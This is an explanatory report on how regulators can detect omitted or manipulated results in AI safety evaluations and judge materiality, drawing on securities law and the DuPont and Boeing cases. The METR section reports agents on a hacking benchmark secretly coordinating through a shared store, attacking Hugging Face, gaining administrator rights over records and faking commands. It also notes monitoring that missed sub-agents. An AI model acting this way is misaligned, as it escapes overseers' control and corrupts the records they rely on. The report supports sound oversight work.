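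According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), a company can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the questions before it has to answer any. The paper proposes that the auditor counter this by using what it already knows about which answers are plausible. A regulator that had seen similar models fail 5% of multi-turn tests, for example, would have reason to doubt a result of zero. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers audits in which the company can't later change its answer to a question. The auditor also knows what kind of model the company uses, which limits the answers the company can invent without contradicting itself. This probably helps less with large language models, which are flexible enough for almost any set of answers to be plausible.

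*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explores a way to detect dishonest answers automatically. In its experiment, the cheating company responds to a question with the model's answer to a different one. The detector learns from about 1,050 models, but these are simple classifiers with five inputs, so it's unclear how well the method would work on chatbots.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit questions instead. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of questions, and the company answers all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then uses private information retrieval to look up a random subset without revealing which answers it reads. If the full set has 2,000 questions, the company must change ten answers instead of two to close a one-point gap. Even then, the hidden sample would exceed the limit about half the time by chance, so a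 company that wants to pass reliably has to change many more. In experiments on three datasets, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of detecting the manipulation. The chance remained very small for a hate-speech dataset in which one group made up only 8% of the cases.

Each lookup in a database of eight gibibytes takes less than four seconds. The company also has to answer five times as many questions as the auditor reads, which is a larger burden than the lookups.

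In a safety evaluation, partial cheating would be harder if the regulator hid which transcripts it had drawn. If 40 of the 2,000 transcripts contained failures and the developer knew which 400 the regulator would read, it could expect about eight failures among them and would have to alter only four to lower the sample's failure rate to 1%. If it didn't know, it would have to alter about 20. But it could also alter all 40, and the regulator would then depend on questions with known answers. Relying on those is a problem with chatbots because they can respond differently to the same prompt each time.

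Having both sides agree on the questions is probably the more useful part of the proposal for finding missing tests. A regulator that could add multi-turn prompts to the set wouldn't have to rely on the developer to include them.

### Cryptographic proofs of results

A developer could prove mathematically that its model produced the reported outputs, without revealing the model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) demonstrates this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a reader verify a statement without seeing the private information behind it. The developer converts the model's calculations into a form the proof system can use. For each test input, it then produces a proof that a model whose weights have a particular hash gave the stated output. Anyone can check these proofs and later ask the developer to prove that an answer given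 to a customer came from the same model.

These proofs would rule out fabricated refusals and show that the weights were the same throughout the test, but they would not reveal missing tests. The developer in the hypothetical evaluation could supply 1,500 valid proofs for its single-turn transcripts, and the 0.4% would look more trustworthy. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proven result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Proving that a grader scored the answers correctly would take further work.

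The proofs were also slow to produce. One proof took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, for a language model with about 250,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Checking it took less than three seconds. The model needs a separate proof for every token it generates, so a 300-token answer would take almost ten days of computing, and 1,500 such answers about 40 years. The developer could run the proofs in parallel or produce them only for challenged answers, but they would still need far more computing power than the test itself.

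Newer systems may improve on these 2024 timings. Godinot and colleagues list later methods for auditing a model without revealing it or its data, but warn that cryptographic approaches can add a lot of computation and usually need the company's active cooperation. Secure hardware is another option, though the regulator then has to trust the manufacturer. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues still thought that tools of this kind would have to become more efficient before anyone could use them reliably on a large scale.

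### Running the tests again

A regulator with access to the model can also run tests itself, but it shouldn't only repeat the ones in the submission. If it reran the 1,500 single-turn prompts, it would probably get a failure rate close to 0.4% and conclude that the submission was sound. To find the omission, it has to run tests the developer didn't report, such as a few dozen multi-turn conversations.

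Re-running tests is better for checking rates than for checking individual transcripts. If a prompt elicits harmful help 20% of the time, a second attempt will usually give a clean answer, even when the original transcript accurately recorded a harmful one. If the original transcript is clean and the second attempt gives a harmful answer, that doesn't prove the developer altered the transcript.

The developer could defeat the check by supplying a safer version of the model or by recognising the regulator's account and treating it differently. To guard against this, the regulator can ask for a hash of the weights and send some of its prompts through ordinary customer accounts. It also needs continued access to the same version, even after a newer model replaces it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue that such access lets outsiders repeat a test and so stops developers from showing only their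 best runs.

Time is often the main constraint on outside evaluators. The EU's Code suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. The Future of Life Institute collected the terms that developers gave outside evaluators in 2025, partly from the companies' own survey answers.

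| Developer | Deepest access given | Longest continuous access | Publication of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early versions of the model before release | Not given | Allowed after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Version without safety training or filters | 2 to 3 weeks | Allowed after company review; no approval needed for tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind | Normal version with filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Google's own staff wrote the reports |
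| xAI | Version without safety training or filters | More than 5 weeks | Allowed after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Version without safety training or filters | Not given | Allowed after release without approval |

The institute found no mention of outside evaluators for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. xAI and Google DeepMind didn't name theirs, so readers can't ask those evaluators what they saw.

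### What evaluators learn about a developer's own tests

Access to a model doesn't give an evaluator access to the developer's records. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of access separately in their three-level taxonomy.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs | Statements about the tests, such as yes-or-no answers |
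| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible words, and further training on the evaluator's data | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals |
| AL3 | Full internal data and custom training | Full internal reports and red-teaming transcripts |

They think these levels match three phrases in the Code, which allows access to follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. If they're right, an evaluator could have state-of-the-art access without reading any of the developer's transcripts. Even at AL3, full internal reports cover only the tests that somebody wrote up.

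Even with AL1, a well-chosen yes-or-no question can be useful. METR, for example, once obtained a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. In the invented case, a regulator could ask the developer whether any test it left out had a failure rate above 1%. The developer would have to disclose the multi-turn results, refuse to answer or lie.

Embedded assessments give outside evaluators much deeper access to systems, staff and documents, similar to an employee's. The evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. The assessment revealed the labelling flaw and showed that the monitoring missed the work of sub-agents entirely.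 METR described the labelling flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

The paper is mainly about the risks of AI that developers use internally, but the same access would help assessors find missing test results. An assessor could ask the engineers which tests they ran, look for those tests in the company's systems and compare the answers with the submission. Whoever ran the 500 multi-turn tests might mention them without realising that they are missing from the submission.

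A developer can weaken an embedded assessment by narrowing its scope, refusing access to particular systems or editing the report. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They say the developer should give evaluators any information they request unless it has a specific reason for refusing, which it must state. They also say evaluators should control their own reports, with the developer having only a narrow right to redact them. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators, but the commitments are voluntary.

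### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The most detailed public example of outsiders checking a developer's records followed a hacking incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found during six days at OpenAI.

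METR's team mainly read a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. At first the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen that way can show how the attack worked, but they're a poor guide to what the other agents were doing. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. OpenAI had chosen these with a simple search for agents that had used the main board.

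The team then tested whether the larger set was complete by drawing 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. Like the log check, this test works because the board was a separate record of what the agents had done. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many of their transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' software environments had restarted, so the dataset contained only a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the margin of error on that 90% figure is roughly six percentage points.

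The test couldn't detect activity missing from both records. Agents also communicated in other places, and OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the main board, agents had administrator rights on the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the board significantly but couldn't rule it out. Roughly 7% of the transcripts also contained commands that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments, and hashing the transcripts afterwards would have preserved the fakes.

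Other limits came from the terms of the investigation. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. The team couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, and couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure directly. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited the public report to 30 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

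The team also had far more text than three people could read, so it relied on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. A regulator that obtained every record from a large evaluation could easily have the same problem.

A reader commenting on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the kind of access that US air-crash investigators get. The criticism seems fair for the scope and the redaction rights. But OpenAI shared more data when METR asked, and the report would have been much weaker without the second set of transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that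 METR thinks a full investigation, which would also cover the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

### Objections to opening the records

Developers have good reasons to limit who reads their transcripts, some of which contain hazardous information. But evaluators can read them on the developer's devices in a secure room and leave without copies, which may be safer than sending them over the internet. Other fields already use similar arrangements. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, lawyers in US patent cases inspect the other side's source code on secured computers and can't take copies, and inspectors from the European Central Bank get read-only access to a bank's systems.

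Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an assessor who works inside a company will overhear things and can't forget them. Companies can keep assessors away from unrelated work, make them sign confidentiality agreements and bar them from joining a competitor for a time. Some senior US bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that an assessor under strict rules might be less of a risk than an employee who can move straight to a competitor. Some risk remains, particularly when the same few organisations evaluate several rival developers.

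Privacy matters if the transcripts come from users' real conversations, but the prompts in a safety test usually come from testers. A developer that built its tests from customers' conversations could remove identifying details or let evaluators read the transcripts only in a controlled setting, as researchers do with sensitive health data. The log check doesn't require the text of any conversation.

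Outside assessments also take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers during an unusually busy period. Standard contracts and a single contact person can reduce the burden. The shortage of qualified evaluators may be the more serious problem, since working inside one company leaves them less time to test other models.

Another worry is that assessors will find something embarrassing or illegal, and that a court could force them to hand over their notes. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach, for example. If assessments are voluntary, only the developers that agree to them take on this risk. That's a good reason to require assessments of every large developer, but not to keep the results from a regulator.

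*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers give the public redacted or high-level summaries and give regulators and trusted outsiders the sensitive details through secure channels. This protects against selective disclosure only if someone at the regulator compares the two versions.

The objections hardly apply to a list of runs and scores that leaves out the prompts and outputs. In the invented case, such a list would still show that 500 multi-turn tests took place and that 34 failed.

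## How to judge whether an omission was material

An omission is material if a reasonable decision-maker would have seen the total evidence differently with the missing results included. The invented evaluation is easy to judge because the 500 missing multi-turn tests contain 34 failures, which raise the overall failure rate above the developer's limit. It would be harder to judge if they contained only three failures, or a single one that was far worse than anything in the submission.

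California's SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements, but "materially" isn't among the 12 terms defined in AGORA's copy of the law. The best-developed definition in US law comes from securities cases, in which investors sue companies for hiding bad news. No court is known to have applied that definition to an AI safety law. It's still useful because the securities cases also involved documents whose authors knew more than their readers and wanted them to reach a particular decision.

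### The total mix of information

In 1969 National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC Industries, offered to take over the whole company in exchange for National securities. The two companies recommended the deal to shareholders in a joint statement. They reported that an investment bank considered the terms fair, partly because TSC's shareholders would get a "substantial premium" over the market price. They left out a letter in which the bank valued one part of the payment at about $3.50 a unit, although that part was trading at $5.25. At the share prices printed in the statement, the lower value cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%.

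In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the US Supreme Court set the standard that courts still use to judge whether an omission was material. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. The investor doesn't have to show that the fact would have changed anyone's vote, but it isn't enough that a shareholder "might" have found it important, since that is true of almost any fact. The Court reversed a court of appeals that had found an omission material without a trial and had complained that the companies published the good news and omitted the bad.

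Under this standard, the bank's letter wasn't so obviously important that the shareholder could win without a trial. The offer might have raised TSC's share price, and the premium over the price a month earlier was still 14%, even with the lower valuation. Showing that a developer published good results and omitted bad ones is therefore not enough, because readers might have found what they needed to know elsewhere in the submission. In the invented evaluation, they couldn't have learned about the problem with longer conversations from the rest of the submission.

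The Court also said that doubts about whether a fact was important should be resolved in the shareholders' favour, because the rule exists to protect them and management controls what goes into the statement. This seems right for safety submissions too, since the developer decides what goes into them.

### Rare events and weak statistics

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude. Basic, a manufacturing company, had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it was. Shareholders who had sold before the merger sued the company. A merger is so important to a small company that even early talks can be material.

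The Court spoke of balancing probability and magnitude, but a reviewer can get a rough answer by multiplying them. A 1% chance of 1,000 injuries and a 50% chance of 20 injuries both work out to an average of 10 injuries. Many people would still worry more about the first, and a safety regulator has good reason to, because society may not recover from the largest accidents.

*Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned how much evidence of harm a company can ignore. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy, and had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011), investors alleged that the company had warned them of possible lawsuits without disclosing that people had already sued. A trial court dismissed the case because the reports didn't establish a statistically significant link between Zicam and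 loss of smell.

The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. Cooley's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality in Life Sciences Securities* quotes the Court's reasoning that regulators act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, so reasonable investors sometimes would too. Statistical significance is still relevant, but it doesn't settle whether an omission was material.

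The Court didn't require drug companies to disclose every report of harm. People who take a common medicine fall ill for many reasons, and the FDA entered nearly 500,000 such reports in 2009, according to a passage quoted by the National Law Review. For reports to be material, there has to be "something more", which can come from their source, content or context. In this case, much of the context came from Matrixx's own publicity. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* recounts that the company had issued a press release suggesting that studies had cleared Zicam, when it hadn't done any on loss of smell. Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* takes the ruling to mean that reports can be material if they're extensive and disturbing enough to prompt FDA action or costly lawsuits.

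The argument against a statistical significance threshold is stronger for AI tests than for medicines. A patient who loses their sense of smell after taking a drug may have lost it for some other reason, but if a genuine transcript contains instructions for a weapon, the model wrote them. The only uncertainty is how often it would do so again.

### Opinions and silence

Safety submissions contain many opinions, such as "we believe the risk is low". In *Omnicare* (2015), a company that supplied medicines to nursing homes had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug companies. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong.

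An opinion can still mislead through what it implies about the work behind it. In the passage quoted by JD Supra, the Court held that a company can be liable if it omits material facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the opinion. For example, an investor who reads that a company believes its conduct is legal will probably assume that the company has asked a lawyer.

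A company doesn't have to mention every fact that counts against its opinion, because a reasonable investor doesn't expect all the evidence to agree (US Supreme Court, 2015). Omitted facts matter only if a reader couldn't reconcile them with a fair reading of the whole document, according to the summary in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2015). A developer could therefore call a model low-risk without mentioning that one junior tester disagreed. Leaving out that its whole biosecurity team disagreed, or that it had run only one short test, would be much harder to defend.

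A developer might also avoid the subject altogether. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions, in which a company says nothing and its silence has no special meaning. Macquarie's subsidiary stored a fuel oil that typically contained about 3% sulphur, and an international rule was about to cap the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5%. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its offering documents. Its share price fell by about 41% when it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined.

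Investors argued that securities regulations required Macquarie to disclose the threat. The Court held that investors couldn't sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), the main anti-fraud rule, even if the regulations did require disclosure. They had to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court compared a pure omission to a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to one who tells them he had dessert.

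This gives companies a reason to write less. The Court had already accepted in *Matrixx* that companies can limit what they must disclose "by controlling what they say to the market" (quoted in the Pink Sheet).

In these five judgments, the Court set or clarified the tests for materiality and left lower courts to apply them. None of the judgments finally decided whether the omission in the case was material, so they contain fewer worked examples than a reviewer might hope for.

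### How far the tests apply to AI safety

A federal court's reading of a federal securities rule doesn't bind a state court interpreting its own state's AI law. The wording differs too, since Rule 10b-5(b) expressly covers omissions that make a statement misleading, whereas SB 53 mentions only statements. A developer could argue that the legislators meant to leave omissions out, and in New York it could add that they deleted a mention of omissions. But the ban on misleading statements would do very little if it didn't cover half-truths, since a literally true statement can usually mislead only because of what it leaves out.

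A regulator has experts and can often ask for more information, so a developer might argue that officials should have asked about multi-turn tests. That argument is reasonable if the submission mentions the tests without giving the results, but weak if officials had no way of knowing that the tests took place.

A more important difference is who bears the loss. Investors risk their own money and can spread it across many companies. A safety regulator acts for people who never agreed to the risk and can't diversify away from a biological attack. The regulator therefore has reason to give more weight to unlikely but severe harms than a securities court would, and to resolve doubts in favour of disclosure.

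The limit on lawsuits over silence applies least well to safety evaluations. *Macquarie* concerned lawsuits by private investors, and the Court stressed that the Securities and Exchange Commission could still enforce its own disclosure rules. It also contrasted Rule 10b-5(b) with Section 11 of the Securities Act, which does create liability for omitting a required fact. The EU's Code of Practice resembles Section 11 because signatories promise to include all relevant results. The state laws are closer to Rule 10b-5(b), although they do require a summary of the results.

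US criminal law treats a false statement to the government as material if it has a natural tendency to influence, or is capable of influencing, the decision of the body that receives it (*Kungys v. United States*, 1988; *United States v. Gaudin*, 1995). This test suits a regulator better than one about shareholders, and it's easier to meet. But it comes from cases about people who lied to officials, and transparency reports under the state laws are public documents, so a court could prefer the securities standard.

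### Three versions of the missing tests

The tests are easiest to compare if the published part of the invented submission stays the same and only the missing results change. The developer still reports 0.4% next to its limit of 1%. The 500 missing multi-turn tests contain one of the following:

- 34 ordinary failures, as before;
- three ordinary failures;
- one severe failure, in which the model gives complete instructions for making a pathogen more contagious. No earlier model has done this, and experts think the instructions would work.

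The last column of the table shows the average harm per test compared with the published results, counting the severe failure as 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one. The figure of 1,000 is invented.

| Missing results | Overall failure rate | Average harm compared with the published results |
|---|---|---|
| 34 ordinary failures | 2% | 5 times |
| 3 ordinary failures | 0.45% | 1.1 times |
| 1 severe failure | 0.35% | 126 times |

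Even with the severe failure included, the full results have a lower failure rate than the developer published. A reviewer who compared only the rates would conclude that the developer had understated the model's safety.

| Question | 34 ordinary failures | 3 ordinary failures | 1 severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the missing results significantly alter the total mix? | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
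| Are they important once probability is balanced against magnitude? | Yes | No | Yes, if the harm is great enough |
| Is the multi-turn rate significantly above the published one? | Yes | No | No, but the content can still make it material |
| Do they undermine the opinion "we believe the model is within our limit"? | Yes | No | No |
| Do they make the published 0.4% a half-truth? | Yes | Probably not | Doubtful |

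All the tests agree on the 34 failures. The model exceeds the limit the developer itself mentioned, and the figure the developer chose to print hides this.

They also agree, less firmly, on the three failures. The multi-turn failure rate would be 0.6%, so the overall rate would stay below 1% whatever the mix of conversations in real use. If the two kinds of test were equally likely to produce a failure, at least three of the nine failures would occur in the multi-turn tests about 40% of the time. A cautious regulator might note that 500 tests can't rule out a true multi-turn rate of up to about 1.7%, and ask for more tests. But the missing results would still have been mildly reassuring. The developer would have broken the Code by leaving them out, since they're relevant to the risk, and the regulator might trust it less afterwards, but neither of these makes the results material.

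The severe failure is material by some criteria but not others. If an earlier model had no such failures in 500 tests, one in 500 would not be a statistically significant increase. Yet most regulators would want to know about it before almost anything else in the submission. At the assumed weight, it accounts for most of the average harm, and it would outweigh the 34 ordinary failures combined if it were more than 34 times as harmful as one of them.

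But it isn't clear which published statement the severe failure makes misleading. The developer reported a rate below its limit, and the full rate is also below that limit. A state attorney general could argue that the developer implied nothing alarming happened by presenting eight refusals next to a low failure rate. If the developer had also written that it "found no sign of new dangerous abilities", the case would be much easier to make. The AI Office wouldn't need a misleading statement, because the Code requires developers to submit transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk.

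Weighing probability and magnitude can also make too many omissions seem material. If a possible harm is large enough, even a rumour of it implies a high expected harm. The "something more" requirement from *Matrixx* is a sensible check on this. In this example, the experts who read the instructions provide it. If an automated grader had flagged the transcript and nobody had read it, a reviewer should have someone read it before calling the omission material.

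A reviewer also shouldn't treat the 1% limit as the test of materiality. With 13 failures among the missing tests, the overall failure rate would be 0.95%, and with 15 it would be 1.05%. These rates are statistically indistinguishable. Fifteen failures would matter more if the release depended on the limit, but 13 would also be material, because the multi-turn failure rate would be 2.6%, more than six times the published figure.

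### Good faith and what the developer knew

The Supreme Court treats materiality as an objective question about how much the omitted fact would matter to a reasonable reader. An omission can therefore be material and need correcting even if the developer made it by mistake. What the developer knew matters when a court decides whether to punish it.

Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 have to show that the company intended to deceive them or was at least reckless. SB 53 is stricter on developers because the state doesn't have to prove intent, but it has the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this exception among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. One argument for the exception is that, without it, a developer could be penalised for a careful scientific judgment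 that later turned out to be wrong, and would respond by writing as little as possible.

Good faith is hard to judge because most of the evidence is inside the company. In *Matrixx*, the company might have stayed silent because it thought the reports were meaningless or because it understood what they would do to its share price. The Court found the second explanation at least as convincing as the first. A reviewer can make a similar comparison by finding out what a developer did after seeing a bad result. If the developer retrained the model, added a filter or briefed its directors, it can't easily claim that it considered the result meaningless.

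Suppose the red team saw the severe transcript but the person who wrote the submission never heard of it. The writer acted in good faith, but the company's statement may not have been reasonable, because a developer that tests for biological risks ought to have a way of getting its worst results to whoever writes the report. If the exception protected companies whose staff don't talk to each other, it would reward bad organisation.

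After an accident, hindsight can make every related test result look important. A reviewer should instead ask what a reasonable official would have thought on the day of the submission, given what the developer knew then. A transcript that seemed to show a harmless software fault may have been immaterial at the time, even if it later turned out to be the first sign of a serious problem. Once the developer discovers the connection, though, it has a reason to update the submission.

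### The objection that regulators will drown in data

The usual argument against wide disclosure duties is that companies will protect themselves by disclosing everything. In *TSC*, the Supreme Court rejected the "might" standard partly because it feared that a low threshold could lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The FDA's half a million reports in a year show that this worry is plausible.

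A developer that wanted to hide the severe failure in the hypothetical evaluation could submit all 2,000 transcripts and rely on nobody finding it. At five minutes each, the transcripts would take one person about 167 hours to read, or roughly a month of full-time work, and real transcripts can be far longer.

But the objection is about volume, and a failure rate takes up only a line. It therefore makes sense to require a summary of every relevant result, material or not, and to use materiality to decide which transcripts and explanations the developer must add. The developer can keep the remaining transcripts until the regulator asks for them.

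The objection is more persuasive when applied to penalties. If a developer could be fined for leaving out anything an official might later find interesting, it would send everything without highlighting what matters. A regulator can avoid this by fining developers only for material omissions and requesting the missing data when an omission is trivial.

### DuPont and PFOA

Two companies in other industries show what can happen when a regulator doesn't get important evidence. DuPont used PFOA, a long-lasting synthetic chemical, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. US law requires a chemical company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk.

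The EPA alleged that DuPont withheld information about PFOA for about twenty years. In 1981, blood samples from workers indicated that PFOA could pass from a pregnant woman to her fetus. DuPont also knew by 1991 that PFOA had reached local drinking water at levels above the company's own exposure guideline.

Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle were dying near a DuPont landfill, obtained internal company documents through a lawsuit and sent many of them to the EPA in 2001. The agency brought its case in 2004, and DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability. It agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. This was the largest civil administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained.

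The penalty was small for a company of DuPont's size, but the later costs were large. An independent science panel set up under a settlement with residents reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017, DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle roughly 3,500 personal injury claims.

The 1981 finding resembles the severe failure in the invented evaluation. It came from a handful of people and couldn't show how often PFOA harmed babies, but it was important because it showed a way the chemical could reach them. A regulator that had known this in 1981 could have asked for larger studies decades earlier.

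### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's omission concerned MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. A group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided how much training pilots would need to move from the previous 737 to the new one. Boeing had a commercial interest in keeping that training short because airlines didn't want to pay for simulator time.

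The FAA group originally understood that MCAS would operate only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, including those just after take-off. In November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the plane, Mark Forkner, learned of the change and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing later admitted that the FAA group wasn't told. In 2017 the group left MCAS out of its final report on training, and pilots' manuals in the US didn't mention it either.

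The group learned of the change only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. Faulty sensor data had activated MCAS on both flights, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the plane worldwide, and the FAA didn't let it fly again until November 2020.

In January 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to postpone the prosecution. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022. His lawyers had argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers hadn't kept him informed.

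The department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025, the department instead reached a settlement of about $1.1 billion that let Boeing avoid prosecution. The judge criticised the settlement but dismissed the charge that November. Victims' families asked an appeals court to intervene.

The omission was clearly material, however likely a crash seemed, because the FAA group was deciding what pilots had to know. But Boeing had told other FAA staff, who worked on the plane's airworthiness, about the wider use of MCAS. This seriously complicates checking a submission, because a regulator can have a fact on file while the officials who need it for a decision don't know it. An AI developer could create the same gap by mentioning the multi-turn tests to one official in a meeting and leaving them out of the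 report that another official uses to assess the model.

### Findings against AI companies

No court or regulator is known to have found that an AI developer broke a safety-disclosure law by leaving out test results. That's weak evidence about how often developers do it, because the laws are new and omissions are hard to detect.

The closest cases are about advertising. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, a company that claimed its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The commission said that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, and that it was 53% accurate in independent tests on general text. Workado settled and agreed not to make accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

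In 2024, the attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool that summarises patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates such figures. Neither case involved selecting transcripts, but in Workado's, as in the invented submission, the company used a figure that might hold for a narrow set of cases to describe a much wider one.
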